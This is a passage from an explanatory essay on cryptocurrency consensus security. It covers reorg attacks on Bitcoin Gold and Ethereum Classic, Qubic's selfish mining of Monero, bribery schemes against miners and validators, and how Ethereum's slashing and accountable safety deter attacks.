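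Some evidence suggests that victims do retaliate. In February 2020, software that tracks reorgs recorded eight on Bitcoin Gold, another spin-off of Bitcoin, involving about $120,000 in total. They seem to include one exchange of four reorgs and two exchanges of two, although nobody knows who took part. These fights are also evidence against the prediction that attackers will be deterred, though perhaps the attackers didn't expect a response because hardly anyone had counterattacked before.

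A victim who counterattacks bears the cost of punishment alone, like Alice in the public goods game, and must also watch the chain constantly and have mining software ready. Moroz and colleagues note that someone who cheats several exchanges at once has more at stake than any one of them, and suggest that the victims might coordinate. But restoring the original chain restores everybody's payments, so each exchange would prefer that another pay for the counterattack. A saboteur is even harder to deter this way, because each round of fighting pushes the coin's price down further.

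### Attacks on smaller coins

Budish found no majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum up to July 2024. Smaller coins have suffered many. His list includes these attacks on Bitcoin Gold and on Ethereum Classic, which split from Ethereum in 2016 and still relies on miners:

| Coin and date | Longest reorg | Approximate time reversed | Reported theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin Gold, May 2018 | 22 blocks | 3.7 hours | $18.6 million |
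| Ethereum Classic, January 2019 | 140 blocks | 30 minutes | $1.1 million |
| Bitcoin Gold, January 2020 | 16 blocks | 2.7 hours | $72,000 |
| Ethereum Classic, August 1, 2020 | 3,700 blocks | 13 hours | $5.6 million |
| Ethereum Classic, August 6, 2020 | 4,200 blocks | 15 hours | $1.7 million |
| Ethereum Classic, August 29, 2020 | 7,000 blocks | 25 hours | Unknown |

The amounts come from press reports and are approximate. Moroz and colleagues give $17.5 million for the first attack on Bitcoin Gold. By either figure, the theft was large for a small coin, at roughly three quarters of the value of an average day's transactions.

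Waiting longer gave recipients limited protection. Before the January 2020 attack, the exchange Binance required 12 further blocks before customers could withdraw deposited Bitcoin Gold. The reorgs went deeper than 12 blocks, and Binance raised the requirement to 20. Even a full day's wait would have been too short for the third attack on Ethereum Classic in August 2020. The three attacks that month also show how little a proof-of-work chain can do to an attacker after a first attack. Whoever carried out the first one kept any equipment they owned and could rent more. Bitcoin Gold's developers changed its hash function after the 2018 attack, but this did not prevent the 2020 attacks.

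Attackers also did not reliably suffer from a fall in the coin's price. Bitcoin Gold fell after the 2018 attack but rose after the one in January 2020, and the price of Litecoin Cash hardly moved after six attacks in July 2019. These are small, thinly traded coins, so their prices are weak evidence of how the market would react to an attack on Bitcoin. But hashpower is easiest to rent for small coins, and the threat of a price collapse seems to be a weak deterrent against attacking them.

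### Qubic's campaign against Monero

In August 2025, a blockchain project called Qubic announced a "51% takeover" of Monero, a currency designed to hide who pays whom. Qubic pays people to run tasks it chooses on their computers, in this case mining Monero. It reported selling the mined coins to pay the miners bonuses and to buy back and destroy its own QUBIC tokens, which supports the token's price.

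The claim was hard to check because Monero blocks don't reveal who mined them. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) identified Qubic's blocks from patterns in the block data and from records that Monero users had collected, then checked them against keys that Qubic published after each week's mining. From August 1 to October 17, Qubic mined an average of 23.4% of all blocks, which was their best estimate of its share of hashpower. Its share approached or passed 50% in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a whole day or week.

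Qubic could still do damage with a minority of the mining power through selfish mining. A selfish miner who finds a block keeps it secret and starts on the next one while everyone else is still looking for the first. As the others catch up, the miner publishes the hidden blocks. If the miner's chain is longer, the others' work is lost. The tactic aims to capture a larger share of the rewards and does not require reversing a payment.

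Qubic's selfish mining campaign wasted other miners' work. Lee and Kim's counts imply that about 1,780 of those miners' blocks, or about 4%, ended up outside the accepted chain. Normally only one block is lost at a time, but reorgs several blocks deep became more common at the height of the campaign. Qubic lost a larger share of its own blocks through the tactic, about 1,230, or 9%. When a Qubic block and a rival block competed at the same height, other miners almost never built on Qubic's, probably because it reached them later. Under those conditions, selfish mining is profitable only for a miner with more than a third of the hashpower. Qubic's share averaged 28.3% during the ten periods when it seems to have been using the tactic.

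Withholding blocks also slows the chain, which makes Monero's puzzle easier for a while afterwards and let Qubic recover some of its losses. Across the ten periods and the gaps that followed them, Qubic earned 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

By Nakamoto's argument, a miner should avoid a strategy that loses money and harms the coin. Yet Qubic persisted for weeks, and its miners had little reason to object while they received bonuses tied to a different token. If the purpose was publicity, a 4% loss of mining income may have been a cheap way to get it. The strategy did not obviously work, since QUBIC lost 43% of its value between August 1 and October 17, while Monero lost only 1%. Lee and Kim caution that prices alone can't show whether Qubic benefited.

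Some Monero users tried to stop the campaign. They connected to Qubic's network, reconstructed its hidden blocks from the messages between its computers, and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Any block exposed in time would have helped every other Monero miner, including the many who had done nothing to expose it. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and later by leaving some transactions out of the block data it shared with its miners. After that, the volunteers could reconstruct a block only once Qubic had released it, too late to affect which chain won.

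## Bribing miners and validators

Qubic attracted hashpower by paying miners more than they could earn from Monero alone. In a bribery attack, someone pays independent miners or validators to depart from the protocol. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues trace research on these attacks to a 2016 paper by Joseph Bonneau. A briber, like someone who rents hashpower, holds a majority only temporarily, so Nakamoto's argument about future mining income does not apply. The miners who take the money do have something to lose, but each has little influence on whether the attack succeeds.

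### The price of a small miner

Suppose a miner with 1% of Bitcoin's hashpower expects to find 2,000 blocks over the next four years. A briber asks it to join an attack that would use as much mining as 20 ordinary blocks and would make the coin worthless if it succeeded. Helping affects the miner's future income only if it changes whether the attack succeeds. Helping therefore costs the miner 0.2 of a block reward in lost mining, which is its 1% share of the 20 blocks, plus the expected loss from making success more likely. If its help raises the chance of success by one percentage point, that expected loss is 1% of 2,000 rewards, or 20 rewards.

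*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) shows that a briber needs to cover only this expected loss. Paying 100 such miners 20.2 rewards each would cost about 6,300 bitcoins at the current reward, while compensating them for the whole collapse would cost about 625,000. If the same hashpower belonged to 1,000 miners with 0.1% each, the bribes would total only about 690 bitcoins, because each miner would have a tenth as much to lose and a tenth as much influence. If every miner were convinced that the attack would succeed, the briber would need to replace only the 20 block rewards they gave up in total, or 62.5 bitcoins.

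These sums assume that a miner's influence on the result roughly equals its share of hashpower. Newman also describes a payment schedule that does not need this assumption. The briber pays for each block added to the attacking chain, with the amount based on how much that block improves the attack's chances. If miners who would never take a bribe hold well under half the hashpower, the only equilibrium is for all the others to accept at every step. This requires the miners to believe that the briber will keep paying.

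Refusing a bribe contributes to a public good, because the miner who refuses gives up the money while everyone who owns the coin benefits. Automatic enforcement may spare Alice the burden of fining Dan, but it still depends on miners and validators turning down Dan's bribes, and each of them would rather leave that to the others.

### Fees as bribes

A transaction fee is the simplest bribe, because it goes to whichever miner includes the transaction. Liao and Katz, in *Incentivizing Double-Spend Collusion in Bitcoin*, took their idea from a real Bitcoin payment whose fee of 291 bitcoins was perhaps a mistake. Their "whale attack" starts as an ordinary double-spend. Alice mines a branch in secret while Bob waits for six blocks and then hands over the goods. If her branch is then shorter than the public one, she publishes it anyway and offers enormous fees that miners can collect only on that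 branch.

Liao and Katz assume that each miner counts only its own hashpower and Alice's, then joins whichever branch offers the higher expected income. Suppose Alice has 20% of the hashpower and is one block behind. If a pool with another 20% joined her, their branch would have a (0.4/0.6)^2, or 44%, chance of winning. The pool would earn half the rewards on that branch, compared with a quarter on the public one. This larger share almost makes up for the risk of losing, so the pool would switch for a bonus of about 5% of the block reward on each block. A pool with 5% of the hashpower would need a bonus of 164%. If Alice were six blocks behind, the larger pool would need a bonus of 7.5 block rewards on each block, and the smaller one more than 680.

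They then simulated the attack using the actual mining pools of summer 2016, with the largest, which had 18.8% of the hashpower, as Alice. When she started six blocks behind, her cheapest plan was to recruit the next four largest pools, giving the coalition 76.4% of the hashpower. The fees averaged 768 block rewards, or 2,400 bitcoins at today's reward. When she started one block behind, the same coalition cost 2.5 rewards, or about 8 bitcoins.

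Recruiting only two pools would have given Alice a slim majority of 53.2%, but it would have been very expensive. With that majority, making up a six-block deficit takes about 109 blocks on average, compared with 13 for the larger coalition. The deficit can grow a lot in that time, and the fees needed to keep the pools on her side grow even faster. Recruiting almost every miner cost about 2,600 rewards because small pools demanded so much.

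Liao and Katz therefore conclude that concentrated mining makes bribery cheaper, while Newman concludes that dispersed mining does. They disagree because only Newman counts the fall in the coin's value. A large pool's hashpower improves its odds of collecting the fee, but a large pool that expects the price to collapse also knows that it may cause the collapse and will suffer much of the damage. Newman's model seems the better guide to Bitcoin, whose miners own expensive specialized machines. Liao and Katz's model may fit small coins better, since the prices of several barely moved after attacks.

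### Side payments and contracts

Whale fees leave the risk with the miners, who collect nothing if Alice's branch loses. Alice could instead pay them in dollars or another coin, regardless of which branch wins. But a miner might take the money and keep mining honestly, or Alice might not pay. Alice could avoid paying honest miners by running a mining pool that offers more than the going rate. Pools already measure their members' work by counting near-solutions to the puzzle, so she would pay only for work done on her branch. The members would still have to trust her to pay.

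A smart contract can remove the need for a briber and miners to trust each other by holding the bribe until the miners prove that they have done what the briber asked. *Smart contracts for bribing miners* (McCorry, Hicks and Meiklejohn, 2018) presented three such contracts when Ethereum still relied on miners.

CensorshipCon exploited the partial reward that Ethereum used to pay for "uncles", valid blocks that did not become part of the main chain. The bribed miners produced uncles on purpose and left the main chain to the briber, who could then decide which transactions to include. Uncle rewards covered much of the bribe. According to *Smart Contracts and Bribes* (2018), a summary by the same researchers on Bentham's Gaze, the briber needed at least 25% of the hashpower and more than the honest miners had.

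HistoryRevisionCon is a contract that pays miners to replace part of the ledger's history. It exists only on the new branch, where it checks that the branch starts at the right block and that other contracts are in the state the briber wants. The example in Bentham's Gaze is a software bug that locked more than 519,000 ether in a set of wallets. The owners could have offered miners a share of the ether to rewrite history so that the bug never took effect. Many people might have approved of this, so a bribe can appeal even to miners who would refuse to help a thief.

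GoldfingerCon is an Ethereum contract that pays Bitcoin miners for blocks that contain no payments. It uses one currency to damage another, like the James Bond villain who wanted to ruin America's gold to make his own more valuable. Checking that a block was empty cost about $0.50. The bribe is paid in ether, so it keeps its value even if Bitcoin's price falls. The founder of the mining pool BTC.TOP had already threatened an attack of this general kind, announcing that the pool had set aside $100 million to "kill" a rival version of Bitcoin if a minority of users created one.

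Bitcoin users usually respond to such threats by proposing to change the hash function, which would make the attackers' machines useless for mining Bitcoin. Bentham's Gaze points out that the change would deter attackers only if no other valuable coin uses the old function. A new function would also allow mining with ordinary graphics cards, which are much easier to rent than specialized chips.

Miners who accept a bribe from HistoryRevisionCon get nothing if the new branch loses. According to Soóki-Tóth and colleagues' comparison of bribery attacks, two designs from *Pay to Win*, a 2019 paper by Judmayer and others, compensate miners even if the attack fails. Both designs make payments on a separate blockchain, and neither side has to trust the other.

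### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

A briber can also promise to pay only if the attack fails. The computer scientist Andrew Miller devised this scheme, and *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) explained it. The promised bribe is the normal reward for siding with the majority (*P*) plus a small amount (epsilon).

At the time, a miner earned 25 bitcoins per block. Suppose an attacker has taken back some payments on a branch that competes with the main one. The attacker promises 25.01 bitcoins to anyone who mines a block on the attacking branch, but only if that branch loses.

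| | You mine on the main branch | You mine on the attacking branch |
|---|---|---|
| Others mine on the main branch | 25 | 25.01 (0 without the promise) |
| Others mine on the attacking branch | 0 | 25 |

Miners normally do best by mining on the branch they expect the others to choose, which is the main branch. The attacker's promise to pay them if the attack fails makes the attacking branch more profitable whatever the others do, so miners needn't believe that the attack will succeed to join it. If they all reason this way, the attacking branch wins and the attacker owes nothing.

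The attacker needs enough money to make the promise credible, but the amount depends only on the block reward and the number of blocks in the branch. For seven blocks at today's reward, it would be about 22 bitcoins. In Buterin's version, the attacker reverses payments to many people at once. Opposing the attack is then a public good, because it would benefit all the victims but no single victim loses enough to organize it.

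The same trick works on the digital court from the public goods game, where a juror loses a deposit if the verdicts disagree. Dan could promise to repay that deposit, plus a cent, to any juror who votes to acquit him when the majority convicts. A juror who cares only about money then does better by acquitting, whatever the others do. If they all acquit him, Dan keeps his own deposit and the money he promised.

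Voters could coordinate to make the attacker pay. If 51% voted honestly and 49% took the attacker's side, the honest answer would win and the attacker would have to pay nearly half of the voters. But each honest voter would earn more by joining the 49%, and if a few did so, the attacker would win for free. Buterin considered larger deposits a more promising defense. If voters on the losing side can forfeit their deposits, the promised payment has to exceed the deposit as well as the reward, so the attacker needs far more capital.

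Victims could also make a counteroffer. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a contest in which each side promises to pay its supporters if it loses. The winner pays nothing, and the loser may owe money to almost half the voters. With 100 voters and a promise of 10 ether each, losing by 49 votes to 51 would cost 490 ether. An attacker who can't tell how rich the other side is therefore takes a serious risk. The post adds that some voters will stay honest anyway or never hear about the offer. A reply mentions the takeover battle between Mesa Petroleum and Unocal as a precedent, in which both companies made shareholders similar offers.

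### Buying votes on Ethereum

A contract on Ethereum can check validators' actions more easily than a contract can check Bitcoin miners' work, because every validator's vote is a signed message. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues built and tested three contracts in 2025 that rely on this. One buys votes, another pays validators to leave, and the third auctions influence over the random selection of proposers. None of the bribed actions is punishable by slashing. In July 2025, setting up each contract cost between $5 and $8 in network fees, and claiming a bribe cost less than $2. Changes meant to make Ethereum more efficient had lowered these fees. Since May 2025, for example, all validators who vote for the same block sign an identical message, so a contract can check thousands of signatures at once.

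PayToAttest, the contract that buys votes, can remove a block that honest validators have already seen. Suppose each slot has 100 votes, an honest proposer publishes a block in the first slot, and the briber is the proposer in the next two:

1. In the first slot, the briber pays validators to vote for the previous block and ignore the new one. Only the honest validators support the new block.
2. In the second slot, the briber publishes a rival block that leaves out the honest one. The briber's own validators and the bribed ones vote for the rival, while the others stay with the honest block.
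3. In the third slot, the briber adds another block to the rival branch and receives the temporary bonus of 40 votes for publishing on time.

If the briber owns or buys 54 votes per slot, the honest block has 46 + 46 = 92 votes and the rival branch has 54 + 40 = 94. All validators then follow the rival branch because it is heavier.

Let *α* be the briber's share of all stake, and *β* the fraction of the remaining stake that belongs to validators who will take a profitable bribe. The attack succeeds if

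2(1 − *α*)(1 − *β*) ≤ 0.4 + *α* + (1 − *α*)*β*.

The left side of the condition is two slots of honest votes, and the right side is the bonus plus one slot of votes from the briber and the bribed validators. The condition holds when the briber and the bribed validators together have at least 53.3% of the stake. A briber with no stake would need about 53% of validators to be bribable. A briber with 10% of the stake would need about 48% of the rest to be bribable, and a briber with 25% would need about 38% of the rest.

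A briber with no stake would never be the proposer, however, and would have to bribe two proposers as well. One with 10% of the stake gets two slots in a row about three times an hour. One with 1% has to wait more than a day. Other arrangements of slots need different numbers of votes, according to the general formulas in the paper:

| Order of proposers | Votes per 100 the briber must own or buy |
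|---|---|
| Honest, briber | 61 |
| Honest, briber, briber | 54 |
| Briber (block kept secret), honest, briber | 21 |

The last arrangement needs far fewer votes because the secret block collects votes for two slots before the briber reveals it. This arrangement works only if the briber plans ahead, whereas the other two let the briber wait for a valuable block and then remove it.

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues calculate that bribing validators to remove a block after its publication would cost less than 0.09 ether in total, or about $330 at the time. About 19,000 validators would each receive less than two cents. They would accept so little because they have little to lose. Most of the reward for voting depends on the part of the vote that concerns checkpoints, so a validator who backs the wrong block during a short fork still receives 74% of the maximum. The profit from choosing and ordering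 a single block's transactions is usually well above the cost of the bribes.

The paper contrasts this with the common belief that attacking Ethereum would cost as much as all the staked ether, then worth about $115 billion. But the $330 only pays for removing one recent block, which Bob can guard against by waiting about a quarter of an hour for finality. Reversing a finalized block would still expose a third of the stake to slashing. A design that finalized every block almost immediately would prevent the $330 attack.

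### Paying validators to leave

A validator's influence depends on its share of the total stake, so a briber can gain influence by paying other validators to withdraw. The PayToExit contract pays validators who prove that they were active and have signed a message to withdraw. No contract could do the same for Bitcoin, because a miner cannot prove on the ledger that its machines are switched off.

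The bribe has to match the future income that a validator gives up by leaving. Ethereum pays each validator more when there are fewer of them, so the last one to leave demands the largest bribe. In the paper's example, the staking service Lido starts with 23.9% of the stake and wants a third, enough to stop finality. About 318,000 validators would have to leave, for a bribe of 9.23 ether each. The paper gives the number of active validators as 123,611, which must be a misprint because it is smaller than the number who would leave. The percentages fit a total of 1,123,611.

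The bribes would total about 2.9 million ether, or roughly $6 billion at the November 2026 price. Lido could reach the same share by depositing 5.1 million ether to add about 159,000 validators of its own. This would tie up more money, but Lido would still own the deposits and earn rewards on them, whereas it would never get the bribes back. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues find that the extra staking rewards alone would never justify the bribes. The briber would need another source of profit worth more than 250,000 ether a year, or a motive such as sabotage.

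The contract also has a loophole that lets a validator leave, take the bribe and rejoin under a new address. The briber could spread the payments over time and stop them if the withdrawn money moved, but the paper leaves that version for future work. Ethereum could make such bribes more expensive by holding departing validators' deposits for longer.

### Auctioning influence over randomness

Ethereum chooses its proposers using a random number called RANDAO, to which every proposer contributes. Each contribution is a signature on the current epoch number, so the proposer can't choose its value, but can withhold the signature by not publishing its block. The last proposer in an epoch can see everyone else's contributions and choose between two results, one with its own and one without. A validator that controls the last three slots can choose among eight. The result determines the proposers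 two epochs later.

PayToBias lets such a validator sell the choice of whether to publish its block. The seller reveals its signature early so that everyone can work out both results. Suppose Carol would be the proposer in three slots if the seller published its block and in five if it did not. She would bid up to the value of two extra slots for the seller to withhold it. Other validators bid for the result that suits them, and the seller earns most by choosing the side with the larger total. The contract checks the timestamps of the neighbouring blocks. A gap of more than 12 seconds proves that the seller skipped its slot, and the contract pays out.

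Bidders can pay validators to skip blocks, which changes the random number used to choose future proposers. The highest bidders get more than their fair share of turns as proposer, along with the income and the power over transactions that come with each turn. The bribe does not reverse or censor anyone's payment. The protocol can't slash a validator for selling a skipped block, because it looks the same as one lost to a power cut. A random number that no participant could influence would prevent these sales.

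### Paying for the act or for success

The terms of a bribe can matter as much as its size. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, analyse a system in which every validator is rational and a briber wants them to sign two conflicting blocks. If validators with a third of the stake do so, the attack succeeds and the coin loses value. A "guided" bribe pays a validator for signing whether or not the attack succeeds, while an "effective" bribe pays only if it does.

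Suppose an attack needs signatures from 34 of 100 validators with equal stakes, and the briber pays for each signature whether or not the attack succeeds. If everyone else is honest, a single validator can take the bribe without doing any harm, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium. If everyone else has taken the bribe, one refusal will not prevent the crash, so the last validator might as well take it too. But there are also equilibria in which exactly 33 validators take the bribe, and the briber pays them even though the attack fails. Each of the other 67 knows that its signature would cause the crash, and refuses if it would lose more than the bribe is worth.

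If the briber pays only when the attack succeeds, a validator who signs alone receives nothing and has no reason to sign. All validators refusing the bribe and all accepting it are then both equilibria.

Confiscating deposits changes the result for bribes that reward the act:

| The briber pays for | Penalty | Is honesty by all an equilibrium? | Is bribery of all an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
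| The act | None | No | Yes |
| Success | None | Yes | Yes |
| The act | Loss of deposit | Yes, if no bribe exceeds the deposit's value before the attack | Yes, if every bribe exceeds the deposit's value after the attack |

Suppose each validator has a deposit worth $66,000, a successful attack would halve the price of the coin, and the briber offers $40,000. A validator who expects the others to be honest will refuse, since it would lose $66,000. One who expects the others to accept will also accept, because its deposit will soon be worth only $33,000. The same penalty and bribe can lead to either outcome, depending on what validators expect of one another.

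More destructive attacks are also cheaper to sustain, because slashing is a weaker deterrent against them. If an attack would make the coin worthless, validators' deposits would become worthless too, so the threat of losing a deposit would not deter anyone who was sure the attack would succeed.

Karakostas and colleagues also estimate the largest bribery budget that slashing can withstand. If the total bribes on offer are worth less than a third of all deposits, there is always an equilibrium in which too few validators accept for the attack to succeed. For Ethereum, that limit was $21.5 billion in January 2024 and would be about $30 billion with the stake and price of autumn 2026. However, validators may not end up in that equilibrium, and the model assumes that the penalty takes effect.

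Slashing makes P + epsilon harder to carry out. The original version pays nothing when the attack works, so validators who had signed conflicting blocks would lose their deposits with no compensation. To take part, they would have to believe that the winning coalition would keep the evidence against them out of its chain. That is a risk to the third premise of automatic enforcement, because the validators facing the penalty could also block it.

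The deposits protect against the most expensive attacks, but as Karakostas and colleagues acknowledge, such penalties do not help against censorship. They also do not deter validators from accepting any of the three bribes on Ethereum, including the two-cent one.

### Reasons to refuse

Some validators will refuse bribes on principle, and others will never notice an offer because they run the standard software and rarely check it. Both kinds count as altruistic in the models. Together they would need about 47% of the stake to stop a briber who has two slots in a row. Buterin suggested that altruism may explain why Bitcoin had survived, since attackers cannot be sure that enough miners will take the money. But unawareness is a fragile defence. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues propose a standard format for bribery contracts and expect profit-seeking validators to run programs that scan for offers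 and accept any that pay enough. Traders already use similar software to find other ways to profit on Ethereum.

Reputation probably matters more to large operators. A company that runs 1,000 validators would have about 31 of them voting in any one slot, so its share of a $330 bribe would be around 55 cents, too little to justify risking its customers. The 0.09 ether figure is therefore better understood as the minimum bribe for validators who care only about money. But a briber could offer a thousand times as much, about $190,000 at the November price, and still profit from an unusually valuable block. Anonymous validators with no customers would ask for less.

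Bribery contracts also leave public traces, including the offer, the amount and the keys of those who accepted, which could deter regulated companies. But this openness also lets validators check that the bribe is funded, and the contracts could use cryptographic proofs to hide who took it. Even a complete list of names wouldn't trigger slashing, because Ethereum has no automatic penalty for selling a vote. Someone would have to organize a boycott or bring a lawsuit at their own expense.

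The lack of recorded cases is the best evidence that these obstacles are real. Budish found that nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin or Ethereum up to July 2024, so no bribe had bought a deep reorg of either by then. This finding is much weaker evidence about smaller favours. Karakostas and colleagues note that bribery is hard to detect when the bribe is paid outside the blockchain. A missing payment or a single lost block would not prove bribery.

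## Slashing: automatic punishment for provable faults

Slashing does not cover the acts that the three Ethereum bribery contracts pay for. It covers only acts that leave a contradiction between a validator's own signatures. eth2book's *Slashing* describes the main ones:

- proposing two different blocks for the same slot;
- casting two different votes for the same target checkpoint;
- casting a checkpoint vote that surrounds another, such as a vote from checkpoint 9 to checkpoint 12 alongside a vote from 10 to 11.

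A validator that runs working software on one machine never signs such a pair, and anyone who has both messages can verify the offence.

A missing vote or payment is much harder to judge, because it can have an innocent cause. According to a16z crypto's *‘Accountable liveness’*, a protocol can prove who stalled it only if most validators are honest and the network delivers messages on time more often than not. If 51 of 100 validators are dishonest, they can pretend that the other 49 never voted, and a newcomer can't tell which group is lying. Double voting can be proved even if neither condition holds.

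### Why conflicting histories expose a third of the stake

Ethereum's rules for finality come from a design called Casper FFG. Buterin and Griffith (2017), in *Casper the Friendly Finality Gadget*, number the checkpoints on each branch by height. A vote links a justified checkpoint, the source, to a later target, and a link needs 67 votes from 100 equal validators to count. Links can skip heights, but the source becomes final only if the target is the very next checkpoint. Validators lose their deposits if they break either of two rules:

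1. Never cast two different votes with the same target height.
2. Never cast a vote that surrounds another of your votes.

Suppose checkpoint A, at height 10, is final. At least 67 validators must have voted for the link from A to a checkpoint at height 11. Now suppose that checkpoint B, at height 15 on a branch that does not contain A, also becomes final. The justified checkpoints leading to B fit one of two patterns:

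- **One of them is at height 10 or 11.** Two different checkpoints at that height then have 67 votes each, so at least 34 validators voted for both and broke the first rule.
- **None of them is at height 10 or 11.** Some link on B's branch must then jump over both heights, say from 9 to 12. At least 34 validators voted both for that link and for the link from 10 to 11, which breaks the second rule.

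This property, called accountable safety, holds no matter how many validators are dishonest or how slowly messages travel. *Combining GHOST and Casper* (2020), which describes how Ethereum combines these rules with its fork choice, reports that researchers have also checked the proof by computer.

Honest validators never have to risk their deposits to keep the ledger running. Suppose the highest justified checkpoint is at height 10, and some validators have already voted for targets as high as 13. Everyone can still vote for a link from 10 to 14 and then for one from 14 to 15, because nobody has voted for a target at 14 or above and no earlier vote can have a source above 10. As long as new blocks keep arriving, 67 honest validators can finalize one without breaking a rule.

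### From evidence to penalty

A validator can be punished only after proof of its fault is included in a block. Buterin and Griffith proposed letting anyone submit a transaction containing the two signatures that prove the fault. The validator would lose its whole deposit, and the sender would receive a small finder's fee.

Ethereum starts with a smaller penalty and expels the validator. About 18 days later it imposes a second penalty, which grows with the amount of stake slashed around the same time and takes the entire deposit if that amount reaches a third of all stake. Any remaining deposit stays locked until about 36 days after a block records the offence.

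Somebody also has to find the evidence, which can take a lot of computing. Ethereum's code includes a reward for the finder but doesn't use it, because a proposer could copy the finder's report and claim the reward. Instead, the whole reward goes to the proposer who puts the evidence in a block. eth2book notes that one searcher is sufficient, and that enough altruistic operators seem to be searching anyway. Other validators pay nothing for the confiscation itself, but the search is a small public good, like the one Alice provided when she paid to fine Dan. It is a minor exception to the premise that nobody has to volunteer to bear the cost of punishment.

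Slashing also works only while validators still have a deposit to take. Validators who once held 67 votes could withdraw their money and then sign a second history that starts from when they still held those votes. Casper defends against this with a withdrawal delay of about four months, a rule that nodes never revert a finalized block, and an expectation that users check the chain every month or two.

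The length of the delay depends on *δ*, the longest time a message could take to reach everyone. If two conflicting checkpoints become final at about the same time, everyone knows of the offence by time 2*δ*. Nodes then reject any block dated after 4*δ* on a chain that has not recorded the evidence. Deposits therefore have to stay locked for longer than 4*δ*. A four-month delay is long enough if messages always reach everyone in less than a month.

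### Draining the silent

Casper's inactivity leak gradually drains the deposits of absent validators so that the rest can restore finality. But the leak creates an exception to accountable safety. Suppose a network failure divides the 100 validators into two halves that cannot communicate. Each half treats the other as absent and drains its deposits on its own version of the ledger. Once the absent half's stake has fallen from 50 units to 25, the present half holds 50 of 75 units, or two thirds. The two halves can then finalize conflicting histories even though no validator has signed contradictory votes. Every validator loses half its deposit on the chain where it was absent. Buterin and Griffith recommend that validators favour the finalized checkpoint they saw first, but in this example each half would have seen its own first.

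### Punishment that spares the innocent

Budish and colleagues worked out when a protocol can punish attackers without hurting anyone else. They call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if it meets two conditions while the price of the coin stays fixed:

- Honest participants can always recover everything they have invested.
- After any attack that makes honest nodes accept conflicting histories, there comes a time when the attackers can no longer recover everything they have invested.

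The fixed price excludes punishment by a market crash. The definition separates three outcomes:

| What follows the attack | Do attackers lose? | Do honest participants lose? | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | Cheap |
| The coin crashes, or users change the hash function and make every miner's machines useless | Yes | Yes | Expensive due to collapse |
| The protocol confiscates only the attackers' stake | Yes | No | Expensive in the absence of collapse |

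Whether a protocol can guarantee the third outcome depends on the attacker's size, on whether honest participants are always online, and on whether message delays have a known limit:

| Honest participants | Message delays | Can a protocol guarantee targeted punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| May go offline | Known limit | No, if the attacker can hold half the resources |
| Always online | No known limit | No, if the attacker can hold a third |
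| Always online | Known limit | Yes, if the attacker holds less than two thirds |

The first result uses the two equal groups whose rival histories a newcomer cannot tell apart. A protocol that confiscated the stake of whichever group published late would punish the innocent whenever that group was honest. This rules out targeted punishment of such an attacker in Bitcoin and in proof-of-stake systems that simply follow the longest chain.

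The second result concerns the dishonest third that deceives two honest thirds while they cannot communicate with each other. Since the delay has no known limit, the dishonest group can sell its stake before the honest groups compare the messages they received, so even a crash in the coin's price would come too late to hurt it.

The threshold of a third applies when the ledger must keep running even if almost a third of participants fail. If it only has to keep running when a share *ρ* fails, the threshold becomes 1 − 2*ρ*. With *ρ* at 20%, an attacker needs 60%, which is the smallest possible overlap between two groups of 80 validators out of 100.

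Budish and colleagues prove the third result by designing a protocol, based on an existing voting system called Tendermint:

1. **Evidence.** An attacker with less than two thirds of the stake needs some honest votes to finalize any block. Conflicting histories therefore leave signed proof against at least a third of the stake.
2. **Delivery.** Validators vote in three rounds instead of Tendermint's usual two. The extra round ensures that proof reaches every honest validator before the guilty can withdraw.
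3. **Confiscation.** Honest validators stop normal voting and use a slower procedure to agree on a new starting state without the guilty stake.

Suppose the attacker controls 60 of 100 validators. After 34 of those 60 lose their deposits, 26 dishonest validators remain against 40 honest ones, so the honest majority can approve the new state. The attacker keeps 26 deposits because it needed only 34 validators to break the rules, and the protocol cannot punish the rest without evidence.

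Together, the second and third results imply that withdrawal delays must be long. Ordinary messages may arrive in seconds, but during an attack validators might need days or weeks to reach one another by other means. Payments can still be processed in seconds, but withdrawals have to wait long enough for that slower communication. Besides restoring finality, the inactivity leak penalizes validators for being offline, which supports the results' assumption that honest validators are always online.

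The third theorem shows that such a protocol can exist, but does not prove that Ethereum is one. Ethereum also uses deposits, accountable voting and slashing, but it lacks the third round of votes. Buterin and Griffith left the exact method of recovery as an open problem.

### Does the stake at risk measure security?

Supporters of slashing often treat the money at risk as the price of an attack. Sreeram Kannan and Soubhik Deb set out the argument in a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*. Let *S* be a validator's deposit, *R* its normal reward, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ the bribes it receives if the attack fails or succeeds. Without slashing, they assume that a successful attack makes the coin worthless:

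| Validator's choice | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses, no slashing | *S* + *R* | 0 |
| Accepts, no slashing | *S* + *B*₁ | *B*₂ |
| Refuses, with slashing | *S* + *R* | *S* |
| Accepts, with slashing | *B*₁ | *B*₂ |

Without slashing, a validator is better off accepting the bribe whenever *B*₁ is greater than *R* and *B*₂ is greater than zero. With slashing, a validator who expects the attack to succeed loses *S* by accepting, so the briber has to offer at least that much. Corrupting a third of the validators would therefore cost a third of the total stake, or about $30 billion for Ethereum in autumn 2026.

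That figure depends on two assumptions. The first is that honest validators' deposits keep their value after a successful attack; Karakostas and colleagues found that a fall in the coin's price makes bribery cheaper. The second is that the evidence reaches a chain that everyone accepts and that carries out the penalty.

*STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) compares this cost with what an attacker could steal. In June 2023, Ethereum held about $410 billion in assets, while a third of its stake was worth only $11 billion. An attacker cannot simply take the assets, though, because nodes reject invalid transactions. The danger is in payments that trigger something irreversible elsewhere, such as an exchange handing over dollars or a bridge releasing coins on another blockchain.

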